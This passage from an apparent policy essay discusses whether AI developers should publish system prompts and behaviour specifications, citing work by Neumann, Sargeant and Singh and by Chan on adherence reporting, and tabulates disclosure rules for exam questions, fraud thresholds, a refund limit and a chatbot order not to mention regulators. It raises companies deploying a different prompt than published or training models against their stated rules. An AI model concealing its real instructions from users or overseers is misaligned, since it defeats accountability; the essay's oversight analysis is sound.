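A dishonest company could publish one prompt and use another. The AI Futures Project expects ordinary corporate law to discourage this, because regulators, investors and journalists punish a lie more severely than silence. It also wants legal protection for employees who report a secret prompt. Companies could black out dangerous details, such as an obscure method of making a bomb, if independent experts confirmed that the hidden passage contained nothing else. A bank could black out a fraud threshold under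 the same condition.

Most large developers weren't publishing their prompts in late 2025. Of the eight companies the Future of Life Institute compared, only Anthropic and xAI published theirs, and Anthropic left out the tool descriptions.

Neumann, Sargeant and Singh (2026), in *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions*, object to treating a prompt as proof of how a model behaves. The same instruction can have different effects depending on its wording, the length of the conversation and the model. Recent US rules for AI also contain terms that are open to interpretation, such as "truthful" and "ideologically neutral". A company could write a prompt that satisfies a regulator while training the model to do something else.

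This is a good objection to certifying a model based on its prompt, but not to publishing the prompt. Neumann and colleagues accept that prompts can reveal what a developer intended and when that intention changed. This can matter a great deal for accountability. WhatsApp's hidden note, for example, was excellent evidence of what the company had told its chatbot to do. A rule's absence from the prompt is much weaker evidence that the rule doesn't exist, because it might be elsewhere in the product.

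*Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* (Chan) proposes that developers also publish evidence of how their models behave. For every behaviour in a specification, the developer would report test results or explain why it hadn't run a test. It would also publish results from real use and describe serious violations and its response to them. Chan suggests developers could eventually use a cryptographic signature from the hardware to show that the prompt in use matches the published one.

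The refund shop could apply this to its own promise to pay valid claims of up to $200. It might report that the chatbot followed the rule in 98% of 10,000 cases. That would leave 200 mistakes, which could be spread evenly or could nearly all affect customers who write in poor English. The report would have to break down the results to be useful.

Chan acknowledges that even accurate percentages can be hard to interpret and compare. Companies might also make their specifications vague, or leave out promises they expect to break. A company with an objectionable rule is unlikely to include it in a published specification, so a perfect score wouldn't show that no such rule exists. Independent testers would still need to look for behaviour the specification doesn't mention.

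Existing duties cover only part of this. Chan reads the EU code as meaning that companies that follow it may have to document adherence for behaviours linked to systemic risks, such as harmful manipulation, but probably not for others. Chan also asks whether businesses that build products on someone else's model should publish their own specifications. These would often be more useful than the developer's for understanding hidden acceptance criteria, because the businesses, rather than the developer, make decisions such as who gets a refund.

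### Who should know what: four rules

These tests give four different results when applied to an exam question, a bank's fraud threshold, the refund limit and an order not to mention regulators.

| Rule | What everyone should know | What the person affected should know | What an auditor or regulator should know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam question | The topics, format and marking standard, and old questions once they are retired | Their result and how to challenge it | The live questions and how often each appears |
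| Fraud threshold | That the bank screens payments, and how often it wrongly blocks them | That the bank blocked the payment, and how to get it released | The exact threshold and error rates for different groups |
| Refund limit | The limit, and the share of smaller claims that staff check | Why the claim went to staff, and how to appeal | The decision records, including mistakes |
| Order not to mention regulators | The order itself, for as long as it applies | Which regulator can help, and how to complain | When the order applied and which conversations it affected |

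The exam question meets all the conditions for secrecy, but only until the examiner retires it. The marking standard doesn't meet them.

A bank also has a good reason to keep its fraud threshold secret, though a weaker one. Thieves can easily change the size of a payment to avoid a threshold they know, and honest customers rarely need to know the exact figure, though they do need a quick way to prove who they are. Because thieves will eventually learn the threshold, the bank should also check some smaller payments at random. The auditor matters more here than for the other rules, since customers can't tell whether the bank blocks some groups unfairly.

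The refund limit is easy to game as well, but secrecy won't stop a persistent cheat, who can find it in ten requests. The shop would do better to publish the limit and check some smaller claims at random. However, publication also informs casual cheats who would never have bothered to probe. If false claims just below $200 rose sharply, the shop could check more of them, ask for better evidence, or lower the limit and announce the change.

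The first premise of the gaming argument doesn't hold for the order not to mention regulators, because the order doesn't rely on a proxy that a customer could fake. At worst, someone who learns about the order could contact an authority that exists to hear complaints. If the company is worried that its chatbot will give bad legal advice, it can tell the chatbot to give the regulator's address without assessing anyone's case.
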